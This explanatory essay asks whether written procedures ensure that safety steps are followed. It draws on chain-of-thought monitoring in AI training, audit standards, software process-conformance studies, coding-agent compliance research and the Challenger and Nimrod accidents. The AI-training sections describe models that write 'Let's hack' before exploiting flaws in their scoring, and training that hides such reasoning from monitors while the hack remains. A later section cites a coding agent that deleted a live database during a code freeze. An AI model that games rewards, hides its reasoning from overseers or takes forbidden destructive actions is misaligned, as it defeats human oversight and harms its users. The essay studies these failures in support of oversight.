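# Does written documentation of development procedures ensure that safety steps are followed?

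## What is the difference between a written, a followed and a verified safety step?

Organisations that build complex software usually write down the steps their staff should take to keep the product safe, such as which tests to run, who must approve a release and which data to keep separate. Companies that train advanced AI models have similar rules, including "the reward function must not read the model's chain of thought". A company can have that rule in writing and still break it, or follow it for years without anyone checking. It therefore takes separate evidence to show that a step is written down, that people follow it and that someone has verified that they do.

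### The example rule

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task, the tools the model may use and the scoring method make up a training environment. The reward function, which gives the score, may be a few lines of code that check whether a program passes its tests, or a second model that rates the quality of an answer.

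A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that current models have to use this text as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can by default understand it. Developers therefore check it for signs of misbehaviour, either by reading it themselves or by using another program. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their scoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists this monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training and behavioural testing.

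The chain of thought is useful to a monitor largely because nobody grades it. If reward depends only on the result, a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. If reward also depends on the reasoning, a model that writes "Let's hack" and then hacks may lose points for the sentence, and training may remove the sentence but leave the hack. This is why a developer would want the rule that reward may depend on the task *x* and the answer or action *y*, but not on the chain of thought *z*. The reward function can then have the form *R*(*x*, *y*) but not *R*(*x*, *z*, *y*).

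Some researchers would not make the rule absolute. Korbak and colleagues accept that supervising the reasoning might sometimes improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues for training monitorability directly, by optimising how much the chain of thought reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including models previously trained against a monitor. A developer that adopted this method would have to rewrite the rule and then make sure its staff followed the new one.

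### From document to safety

Eight conditions must hold for a sentence in a policy to result in a model whose reasoning developers can trust, and almost all of them can fail even if the document is perfect.

1. Someone writes the rule down, in words that staff read the same way. If "reward function" might or might not include a second model that grades answers, a team can pass the reasoning to that grader and believe it has complied.

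2. The rule covers the real risk. The example rule leaves gaps, because training can shape the reasoning indirectly. The same model weights produce both reasoning and answers, Korbak and colleagues point out, so rewarding answers that look good may tidy up the reasoning too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives another route: the company trained the model partly on transcripts from earlier models, and some of that data had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. A filter is not a reward function, so the letter of the rule permits it.

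3. The people concerned know the rule. An engineer who joined last month may build a new environment from an old template that hands the whole transcript, reasoning included, to the scoring code.

4. Somebody owns it. The AI safety group Redwood Research looked for an explanation after a technical error let Anthropic's reward code see chains of thought in about 8% of training episodes. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping the mistake out of all of them. The author labels this wild speculation, but it describes a gap that no wording of the rule would close.

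5. Staff and systems carry it out every time. Nobody has to decide to break the rule. A software update that changes what text reaches the scoring code is enough, and the engineers who run the training may notice nothing.

6. A truthful record exists. A reviewer can tick "does not read reasoning" for forty environments after opening three. An automatic log can also mislead, if it stores the input that the scoring code should have received instead of the input it did receive.

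7. Someone checks, and checks for this fault. Before training, Anthropic screened its environments for exploitable scoring and for mismatches between prompt and reward. Staff found and fixed numerous problems, but missed some, and the company has not measured how effective the screening is. An environment could also pass a screen of that kind and still show the reasoning to the reward function, if nobody was looking for it.

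8. A failure has consequences. Here that means a repair more than a punishment: someone fixes the environment, goes back to an earlier version of the model, or stops treating its reasoning as reliable evidence. If the reviewer files a ticket and the training run goes on as before, the check has changed nothing.

An engineer who understands a well-designed rule and follows it protects the model's reasoning even if no record exists and nobody checks, though the company cannot show that the rule was followed. Checking does not make the model safer until someone acts on the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards federal agencies use, makes the same point about security in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, where it calls assessment "an information-gathering activity, not a security- or privacy-producing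 activity".

### Procedures, records and two kinds of effectiveness

A documented procedure is a written statement of the steps that staff or systems should carry out, though usage varies. The international quality standard ISO 9000, as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Procedure*, defines a procedure as a specified way to carry out an activity, whether or not the procedure is documented. A quality-management glossary hosted by the International Atomic Energy Agency defines a documented procedure as one that is "established, documented, implemented and maintained". Under that definition, a rule that everyone ignores would not be a documented procedure, so documented procedures would be followed by definition. If the term means only a written statement, whether people follow it remains an open question.

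A record is a document or log that a person or system makes when carrying out a step, as evidence that it was done. For example, the company's policy on reward functions is a documented procedure, while a file of the exact text each reward function received in a given week is a record. NIST's glossary entry *records* lists forms, reports and test results as examples, and describes records as a basis for verifying that an organisation and its systems perform as intended. NIST defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled, so a log does not verify a step until someone reads it and confirms that the requirements were met.

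Financial auditors distinguish between a safeguard, or "control", that is badly designed and one that doesn't operate as designed. *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, defines the two tests. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its purpose if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether the control does work as designed and is operated by such people. The example rule has a design problem if training can shape the reasoning without any reward function reading it, and better wording may fix that. If a bug lets the reward function read the reasoning despite the rule, the problem is in its operation, and better wording won't fix it.

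Under the accounting standard, PCAOB also allows an auditor to call a control effective even if it has sometimes failed, because internal control offers reasonable, not absolute, assurance. That tolerance may not carry over well to model training. Redwood Research considers it plausible that exposing the reasoning in fewer than one episode in 10,000 could affect a model's behaviour, particularly if those episodes fall near the end of training. The number of lapses a safety step can tolerate depends on the effect of each lapse, and nobody has a good measurement of that effect for this rule.

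### How an auditor finds out

NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, supports the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which requires US federal agencies to run information security programs and have them evaluated every year. The guide has assessors check separately whether a step is written down and whether it is followed. For backups, Revision 4 has the assessor determine whether the organisation "defines a frequency" and then whether it conducts backups at that frequency. An agency that defines a frequency but makes no backups passes the first check and fails the second. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) applies the same split to organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. The assessor checks whether the organisation has defined who may hold an administrator account, and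 then whether only those people have one.

An assessor can answer such questions by examining, interviewing or testing. Revision 5 of the guide, which replaced Revision 4 in 2022, keeps these methods, according to NIST's glossary entry for *assessment method*.

NIST's definition of examining includes inspecting logs, technical safeguards and activities as people perform them, as well as reading policies. For the example rule, an assessor would read the policy, the source code of the reward functions and a log of the text those functions received. The policy shows that the rule exists and how it is worded, but not whether it is followed. The source code is better evidence, though it can mislead if another component has already merged the reasoning into the field marked "answer". The log is the most direct evidence of what happened, provided that it is complete and accurate. Some activities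 leave no documents, so the assessor has to rely on other evidence for them.

Interviews can show whether the people who build environments have heard of the rule, how they interpret it, and whom they would call if they saw a breach, which the files may not record. But an honest engineer can say that no reward function reads the reasoning and be wrong, because people don't see this kind of bug unless they look for it. The PCAOB ranks asking people as the weakest kind of evidence, below watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control independently, and does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient to conclude that a control is effective.

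Testing means operating the safeguard under specified conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. Redwood Research describes a test that closely fits the example rule. The tester takes a random sample of the model's attempts, replaces only the chain of thought (*z* in the notation above, with *x* and *y* unchanged), and runs the reward function again. If the score changes by more than its normal variation between runs, the reward function is reading the reasoning. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, since a grading model might read the reasoning but ignore that particular change. The test also covers only the sampled environments as they are on the day it is run. It cannot show whether the rule was the right one, and it can show whether last month's training run followed the rule only if someone kept the old code and inputs.

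The rarer a fault is, the more examples an auditor must read to find it. Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward function would probably have exposed a fault that affected 8% of episodes, if the reader knew what to look for. The chance that 100 random examples all miss such a fault is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. If the fault affected one episode in 10,000, 100 examples would miss it 99% of the time, and an auditor would need roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Automated testing can check that many examples, but a person with a checklist can't.

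A reader learns little from the word "audited" without knowing what the auditor did. NIST grades each assessment method by depth (how rigorous and detailed the work was) and coverage (how many and which things the assessor looked at). Under the PCAOB standard, tests over a longer period give more evidence than tests over a shorter one. Negative findings can also be ambiguous, since "other than satisfied" in Ross and Pillitteri's scheme can mean either that the organisation failed to meet a requirement or that the assessor could not get enough information to tell.

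### Three questions in one

Whether written documentation ensures that people follow safety steps is really three questions, and they call for different evidence.

Taken literally, "ensures" means "guarantees", so one well-established case of an organisation breaking its own clear written rule is enough to refute the claim that documentation ensures safety steps are followed.

It is more useful to ask whether writing a step down makes people more likely to carry it out than whether it ensures that they do. Answering this requires comparing teams with and without a written procedure, or one team before and after it adopted one, because single failures cannot settle the question. It also requires a measure of practice that does not come from the procedure itself. Even then, the comparison can mislead, because careful organisations may both write more down and do more of what they wrote, in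 which case their care explains both.

A legal duty to document safety steps might further raise the odds that they are followed, but laws differ in what they require. Some require only a published document, while others also make a named person responsible, require an outside audit and fine those who fail it. If a law of the second kind works, the document may have contributed little. Comparing the number of known failures before and after a law takes effect is a poor way to judge either kind, because a law that makes companies report their lapses can raise the count even as lapses become rarer.

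## How closely do software teams follow their written development process?

Researchers who compare a team's written process with its actual work keep finding gaps. In one study, the two differed in half of the cases checked. Most software teams keep their code in a version-control system, which stores every version of every file, along with when each change was made and who made it. Researchers can often use these saved changes, called commits, to reconstruct the order in which people worked without asking them, and then compare that order with the written process.

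Nico Zazworka's University of Maryland dissertation, *Process Conformance Testing*, covers four studies of eight software processes, some in classrooms and some in professional settings. Developers violated all eight in some way, so a written process doesn't guarantee that developers will follow it. But even one lapse in a thousand would count as a violation. The individual studies give a better idea of how large the gaps were and whether they mattered.

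### Turning a process into a rule that a machine can check

Zazworka's method has four steps, which the researchers repeat as the project goes on.

1. A manager and an analyst, who should preferably come from outside the team, write down the process, its purpose and the data that the team already collects. They then decide which patterns in the data would show a violation.
2. A program searches the data for those patterns, for example every night.
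3. The analyst investigates what the program finds, by reading the code or interviewing developers, because some alarms are false and some violations have a good explanation.
4. The manager and the analyst correct the rule, change the process to fit the work, or press the team to follow it.

The method checks for violations because conformance is much harder to prove. No dataset records everything that a process requires of people, least of all what they should think about.

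Zazworka, Stapel and colleagues (2010) tried the method in *Are Developers Complying with the Process*, with 14 students taking a course in Extreme Programming (XP) at Leibniz Universität Hannover. XP is a way of developing software in short cycles with a set of fixed habits. Two teams of seven each built a working product in five days, one a tool for logging working time and the other for assigning exam rooms. The teams spent the first day planning and the other four programming. Each night, analysts in Maryland examined the day's commits and sent a report to the teachers in Hannover before work began again.

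One XP habit is test-driven development, in which a programmer writes an automated test before writing the code that it will check. The students had to name their files in pairs, so that the code in "SomeName.java" had its test in "SomeNameTest.java". Suppose a student adds a class (a unit of Java code) called Room. The check then runs as follows:

1. Find the first commit that contains Room.java.
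2. Find the first commit that contains RoomTest.java.
3. Report a violation if the test does not exist, or if the code arrived in an earlier commit than the test.
4. Repeat this for every new class that day, and divide the number of classes that pass by the total.

The first version of the rule raised false alarms about Java interfaces, which list the functions that a component offers but contain no working code to test, so the analysts exempted them. They could not stop the rule from passing students who wrote the code before the test but committed both files together. True conformance may therefore have been lower than the figures below.

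| Programming day | Time-logging team: new classes with test first | Room-assignment team: new classes with test first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 11 (27%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| 2 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 3 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| 4 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| All | 9 of 26 (35%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |

Together the teams followed the rule for 23 of 47 classes, or 49%. They had just learned the practice and knew it was part of the course. The students gave a similar account in an anonymous questionnaire. None said they always wrote the test first, four said they did so most of the time, eight sometimes and two never. They explained that they had put features for the customer first.

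Before the third day, the teachers discussed the violations with the students. The time-logging team followed the rule for 4 of 18 classes before the discussion and 5 of 8 after it. A single reminder may have helped, though eight classes are too few to be confident.

### Why order is easier to check than quality

The program checks the order of steps by their dates, which don't show whether a test is any good. An empty file called RoomTest.java would satisfy the rule if it were committed at the right time. Zazworka and colleagues therefore added a second kind of rule, which flags tests that run less than 70% of the lines of code or less than 70% of the branches (the alternative paths that a program can take).

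These thresholds catch the empty file, but a test can run every line of the room-assignment code without checking whether two exams ended up in the same room. Only someone who knows what the code should do and how it might go wrong can judge whether a test would catch the faults that matter. Similarly, a log can show that a safety evaluation of an AI model ran before release, but an expert has to judge whether the evaluation could have found the danger.

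Some rules are too vague for researchers to check even the order of steps. XP also asks for continuous refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does, but the researchers found no good description of how much refactoring is enough. They therefore counted a team as breaking the rule only if it never refactored or did all its refactoring in one phase. Neither team broke the rule by that standard, though three of the 14 students said they had never refactored.

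The teachers enforced only part of a third practice, switching programming partners. They reshuffled the pairs every morning, but the students were supposed to change partners themselves with each new task. The room-assignment team never switched within a day and committed nine violations. The time-logging team switched as instructed until the last day, when it had more tasks to complete and committed five violations.

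It is less clear that any of this harmed the software, since the researchers found no relationship between conformance and product quality. The team that switched partners less was somewhat more dependent on particular people, though. In the worst case, it could lose three of its seven members before the rest knew less than 80% of the code, while the other team could lose four.

### A professional project

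Students in a one-week course may behave differently from professionals with a contract to fulfil. *Tool Supported Detection and Judgment of Nonconformance in Process Execution*, by Zazworka, Basili and Shull, applied the same approach to the records of a two-year aerospace project in which seven programmers wrote 83,000 lines of code. This study is the closest to safety-critical work of those described here, but it covers a single project, and the researchers examined only the first two of its four phases.

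The written process required programmers to test and review each component until they found no more defects. Every week they reported which components had completed both steps. The researchers compared the completion dates with the version-control data and flagged any component that somebody had changed after the later of the two steps. By 8 October of the first year, there were 24 such components.

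Some of these changes were harmless, such as a corrected comment or new indentation. The researchers read the changes to eight randomly selected components. Five included changes to what the program did, which should have sent the component back for testing and review. In one of them, programmers had changed about seven times as many lines as the component contained when it passed. However, the programmers may have repeated the tests and forgotten to update the dates, in which case only the record was missing.

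The project's plan had drifted much further from the work. It listed every class the programmers should write, with start and end dates. Halfway through the first phase, the code contained 441 unplanned classes, which outnumbered the planned classes that existed by then. A participant explained that the programmers had split large classes into smaller ones and had not reported it because the process had no step for reporting it. Splitting the classes may well have been good engineering, but the manager could no longer use the plan to judge progress, and the first phase finished two weeks late.

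*Process Conformance Testing* reports other violations that had good reasons. For example, students broke the partner-switching rule partly because it required them to switch too often. A count of violations therefore includes both careless work and sensible departures from a bad rule, and only an analyst's follow-up can tell them apart. This checking added 3.4% to the cost of the work in the professional setting and 12.1% in the classroom, so cost alone is a weak reason not to do it.

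Steps that consist of reading and thinking are harder to observe, because a finished review looks much the same whether or not the reviewer followed the procedure. Zazworka and colleagues cite a classroom experiment by Lanubile and Visaggio, who gave some reviewers a checklist for finding defects and others a scenario to follow. The two researchers concluded that they could trust fewer than a third of the checklist group to have used the checklist, and only a fifth of the scenario group to have followed the scenario.

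### How small companies shed their procedures

Version-control data can show a lapse on a particular day, but researchers have had to ask the people involved to learn how teams gradually stop following a process over the years. In *Investigating Software Process in Practice*, Coleman and O'Connor held 25 interviews, mainly with the managers responsible for development, at 21 Irish software companies with between 3 and 160 employees.

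Coleman and O'Connor describe a cycle they call process evolution. A company adopts a fuller process, usually because customers have complained or a larger contract requires it. Then, on a small project, the team leaves out some steps, and often does not restore them for the next one. They call this process erosion. The company ends up with what they call a minimum process, the least work and paperwork that still meets its business goals, and keeps it until the next crisis.

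One company had introduced ISO 9000 but no longer followed it closely because its recent projects were small. At another, testers wrote less thorough test specifications than they had in the mid-1990s because they had too many projects at once. Their managers knew this and accepted it. Another manager could not get weekly status reports from the developers, especially the good ones, and described the best as "literally in mutiny".

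The managers regarded requirements, design and testing as essential because these were closest to the product, but thought they could often leave out quality documents, measurement, planning and estimates. This ranking puts safety records at risk of being left out too. A note of who approved a release, or which data a team excluded from training, adds nothing that a customer can see.

Few of the 21 companies had adopted formal standards, for similar reasons. Three held an ISO 9000 certificate and one more was working towards it. None used CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration), a model for rating how mature an organisation's development process is. Managers thought CMMI excessive for a small company that might have to deliver a product in three months. A medical-device company with 19 employees tried to follow ISO 9000 from the start, but gave up because the paperwork overwhelmed its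 few engineers. Another manager complained that a company could obtain the certificate without any control over its source code. If that is true, the certificate is weak evidence of how a company works day to day. Many of the companies preferred a cut-down version of XP, partly because it required less documentation.

Sánchez-Gordón and O'Connor (2016), in *Understanding the gap between software process practices and actual practice*, studied three even smaller companies in Ecuador, with 7 to 17 employees each. They interviewed four managers, held group discussions with ten developers and read the companies' documents. Only one company had written down any of its processes, and it did so to obtain a quality certificate. None planned to adopt a software quality standard, even a lightweight one designed for very small firms, because they did not think standards suited the way they worked.

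The Ecuadorian companies cut testing when time ran short. One project manager said they could not run all the tests they had planned when a customer urgently needed something. Staff wrote test reports only when they thought it necessary. The oldest company had software for recording working hours, but its staff had a low opinion of the data. Two companies had a help desk with a written procedure for requests, but at one of them customers still phoned or sent WhatsApp messages.

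But all three companies took the list of requirements agreed with the customer seriously. They had learned its value in disputes, when customers demanded unpaid work that nobody had mentioned before. One company had started with no such list and was now steadily improving the one it had. These developers therefore did not object to writing documents as such.

Both studies rely on small groups of companies, some of which the researchers found through personal contacts, and on what people chose to disclose. A manager who admits to cutting tests is probably telling the truth, but nobody counted the tests, so the interviews cannot show whether these companies skipped a tenth of their tests or most of them.

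### The case for documents that describe an ideal

In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argue that software teams should keep writing documents even if the work never matches them. They agree that no team has ever designed software in orderly steps from requirements to finished code, and they expect that none ever will. Customers do not know exactly what they want. Designers discover important details only while building, and some of those details force them to change earlier decisions. Requirements change for outside reasons, people make mistakes, and a company may save money by reusing old code that fits badly.

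The ideal process is still useful to software teams. Designers can use it to decide what to do next, and a team that tries to follow it will backtrack less than one that improvises. A standard process also lets people move between projects, and managers and outside reviewers can measure progress against it.

Parnas and Clements use "faking" to mean writing the documents the team would have written if everything had gone to plan. When designers discover an error, they correct the document where it occurred and every later document that depends on it, so that the result reads as if they had got it right the first time. Parnas and Clements compare this to mathematics, where the published proof is usually much tidier than the first one found. The team also records the alternatives it rejected and why, so that later programmers need not repeat the reasoning.

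This works for a design document, because its reader wants to understand the program as it is now, but it would defeat the purpose of a record of a safety step, whose reader wants to know what happened. If a developer tests a model after release and then tidies the files so that the test appears to have come first, the documents are rational and consistent but false. The argument therefore supports writing down an ideal procedure, but not idealising the record of whether people followed it.

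Parnas and Clements also argue that documents stay accurate when people need them for their own work, which fits the evidence from small companies. Programmers who regard documentation as an afterthought for some bureaucrat, they argue, will produce documents that nobody can use, which confirms the programmers' low opinion of it. Their example of a document that people needed is the requirements document for an aircraft's software, which testers were still using to choose their tests years after the software entered service. The programmers in Zazworka's study did not need the aerospace plan in this way, and could split a class without opening it.

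They recommend describing each step by what it should produce, because managers can't see what people are thinking. For example, a reviewer can inspect the result of "write a list of hazards, each with a test" but not of "think carefully about hazards".

### Written rules when AI agents write the code

Developers now also write procedures for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. The instructions go in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session, so the agent is unlikely to miss them the way a new employee might. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of such files with 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 projects.

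The researchers put much of their work into finding out which instructions could be checked. They used a language model to extract 8,726 instructions that were explicit and concrete enough to act on. The model classified 6,552 of these as leaving evidence in the resulting files. That is probably an overestimate, since human checks showed that the model applied this label too readily. The researchers obtained working scripts to check 4,123 instructions, fewer than half of the 8,726. Instructions about building and running software were especially hard to verify. "Run the linter" (a program that looks for common coding mistakes) is clear, but the finished files don't show whether the agent did it.

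Agents followed instructions more often than not in the cases where Voria and colleagues could measure compliance. The agents followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. This split may partly reflect thin data, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit and could therefore score only 0% or 100%.

This study had no comparison group without instructions. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of written guidelines. It tests agents against 823 policies from the written guidelines of 12 software projects. Giving agents the policies in advance raised compliance modestly, by 8.75% on average. The paper also cites a 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on code changes.

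Agents are in one respect easier to audit than people, because their tools can log every action they take. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) uses such logs to judge whether agents obey open-source communities' rules about AI. The 455 rules it collected from 102 communities include bans on AI contributions and requirements to disclose the use of AI or to verify a change before submitting it. An agent's code can pass every test and still break such a rule. A complete log shows whether the agent ran the linter, for example, which the finished code would not reveal.

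The people who should check the agents' work may skip steps too. On the code-sharing website GitHub, a pull request is a proposed change that others can review before somebody merges it into the project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' requests lacked a review less often than the human ones (29% against 35%). The paper's figures also imply that at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones.

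The content of reviewers' comments did differ. On agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human requests. Most of the rest fell into a category that mixes detailed criticism with remarks such as "thanks". A review entry, like the date of a test file, shows that a step took place but little about how well it was done. Some reviews can also go unrecorded, because a maintainer who reads a change carefully and merges it without comment may leave no trace of the review.

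*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests over time. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written pull requests had no independent reviewer. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

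Neither study of code review established which projects had a written rule requiring it, so the figures measure how often people review code, not how often they break a rule. In projects that do require approval from someone other than the author, the spread of agents has made that wording ambiguous, because a developer can approve a change their own agent wrote and sincerely believe they followed the procedure.

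## Why do written safety steps get skipped?

Some of the lapses in software teams had simple causes, such as an urgent customer, a vague rule or a plan that programmers never needed to open. Sociologists and accident investigators have proposed broader explanations, which lead to different conclusions about whether more documentation would help. Most of these explanations rest on theory or on close study of a few organisations, so they are better evidence of how a step can fail than of how often steps fail.

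### Rules adopted to satisfy outsiders

An organisation may adopt a rule because outsiders expect it to have one. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that laws, courts, professions and public opinion help define what counts as a responsible organisation. An organisation that fits the definition can more easily win support and resources and avoid claims of negligence, even if nobody knows whether the rule works.

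General rules often suit particular cases badly, and rules from different outside bodies can contradict one another. Enforcing them all would slow the work down, and inspecting closely would create a public record of failures. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations avoid this problem by decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy while daily work goes on unchanged. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and make inspection a formality. This does not require anyone to lie, because people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and outside bodies such as accrediting agencies tend to accept that assumption.

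Meyer and Rowan give American schools as an example. Schools once provided fairly specific training, and evaluators judged them by strict criteria of efficiency. Later, schools offered services that were harder to define, and evaluators looked at certification instead. A school can therefore have all the right credentials while collecting little information about what its pupils learn. Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling wherever outsiders find the product hard to judge, including in research and development units. Outsiders have this difficulty with AI developers too, since no customer can tell whether a developer keeps its models' reasoning away from the reward function.

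If this account is right, requiring more documents will add paperwork but do little to change the work. Inspections might change it, but inspectors can also end up checking only the documents. After the fatal 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that safety audits had "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave quotes this evidence in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) and describes the same fault in military audits.

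Meyer and Rowan offered their theory as propositions for others to test, and later work has complicated it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a second kind of decoupling has become more common, in which staff follow the policy but the policy does little to achieve its goal. An auditor who checks only whether staff carried out the step would miss this problem. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, describes almost the reverse of the original theory. Using data on community policing from a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies, Desai finds support for the idea that organisations sometimes adopt a visible practice but avoid writing a policy for it, so that outsiders expect less and the organisation can drop the practice later. A missing policy document is therefore weak evidence that nobody does the work.

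### Work as planners imagine it

Even people who sincerely want staff to follow a procedure can write one that doesn't fit the job. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, calls this the gap between work as imagined and work as done. Designers, production planners and auditors all have to imagine how other people work (Hollnagel, 2014). If they picture a quiet room, working tools and one task at a time, the people doing the job will have to change or skip some steps.

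The Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), shows how widely documentation can differ from practice. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. According to the safety case, the cross-feed duct, a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage, was used only while the engines were starting. In practice, it was routinely used throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases, attributes the error to a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft.

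If the same planners had written more pages, they would probably have made more mistakes of this kind. A procedure that planners write with the staff concerned, and revise when the work changes, is more likely to describe something people can do. In an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, Hollnagel also warns against assuming that the imagined version of the work is correct. For example, the 441 unplanned classes in the aerospace project that Zazworka and colleagues studied were as much evidence of a problem with the plan as of a problem with the programmers.

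### Small departures that become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had leaked past rubber seals in a booster rocket. The official commission suggested that NASA managers had broken their own rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study this misconduct and examined the three most controversial apparent violations in depth. She found that all three were "completely in accordance with NASA rules", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. For instance, the commission had mistaken NASA's formal waiver procedure for a reckless habit of waiving requirements.

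In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan attributed the accident to what she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage to the O-rings after earlier flights, worked out the cause and made a repair, and the next flight returned safely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the repairs seemed to work. Each approval to launch made the next one easier. Engineers warned about the cold before the last launch but did not have enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that engineers and managers had together developed a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

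The shuttle programme's past success was much weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. If a fault destroys one launch in 50, there is about a 62% chance (0.98^24) that the first 24 launches all survive.

Scott Snook described a related process, practical drift, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Separate units had each adapted the written procedures to suit their own work. The adaptations caused no trouble until an unusual situation arose in which each unit relied on the others to follow the original rules.

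The two cases suggest different remedies. Snook's units might have benefited from an up-to-date document describing what each unit did. NASA already had a thorough written process, and its staff used it to approve each departure from the standard. More paperwork of that kind would only have recorded the drift in greater detail. A fixed written limit might have helped if reviewers had compared each new exception with the original standard rather than the previous exception, and if somebody had been willing to stop a launch to enforce it.

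### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received fire and smoke warnings. They carried out their emergency drills and turned towards Kandahar airfield, but they could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), the source of this account, reports that every crew member had acted as trained.

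After leading a two-year inquiry into the loss, Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the hot duct. Engineers had introduced the design flaws behind this in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. It is quite possible that no part of the aircraft failed on the day, according to *MASSC Issue 3*, so following the flying and maintenance procedures exactly would not have saved it.

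A good safety case might have done so. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for every military aircraft, to find catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built and modified the Nimrod, did the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the *London Review of Books*.

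All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as a matter of documenting what they already knew, and the result was full of errors, of which the mistake about when the duct was in use was only one:

- The safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire later broke out. No such system existed there.
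- It relied on insulation around the hot ducts, but the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing altogether from some parts.
- It rated fuel leaks as improbable, at one leak from a coupling per million flying hours. Maintenance crews had been dealing with about 30 a year in 1988, and in 2006 the aircraft in operation still had about one a fortnight.
- It overlooked the danger that fuel might escape from a valve during refuelling and run back into the fuselage, although earlier flights had shown that this could happen.

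People also skipped the steps that should have caught these errors, or treated them as a formality. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73, the fire hazard from the duct. According to the Review's executive summary, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in these categories. The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully and failed to follow its own safety management plan. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The final sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation. The MOD team later classed H73 as tolerable. When a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, nobody learned the lesson Haddon-Cave thought they should have.

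The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The complete version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Meanwhile, the MOD was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that ambitious staff had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 their careers depended on controlling their budgets.

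Haddon-Cave called the outcome "paper safety" and argued that such documents had become dangerous in themselves. For example, a reader who believed that the nonexistent fire suppression system would put out a fire automatically had less reason to ask how one might start. On that point, the aircraft might have been safer with no document at all.

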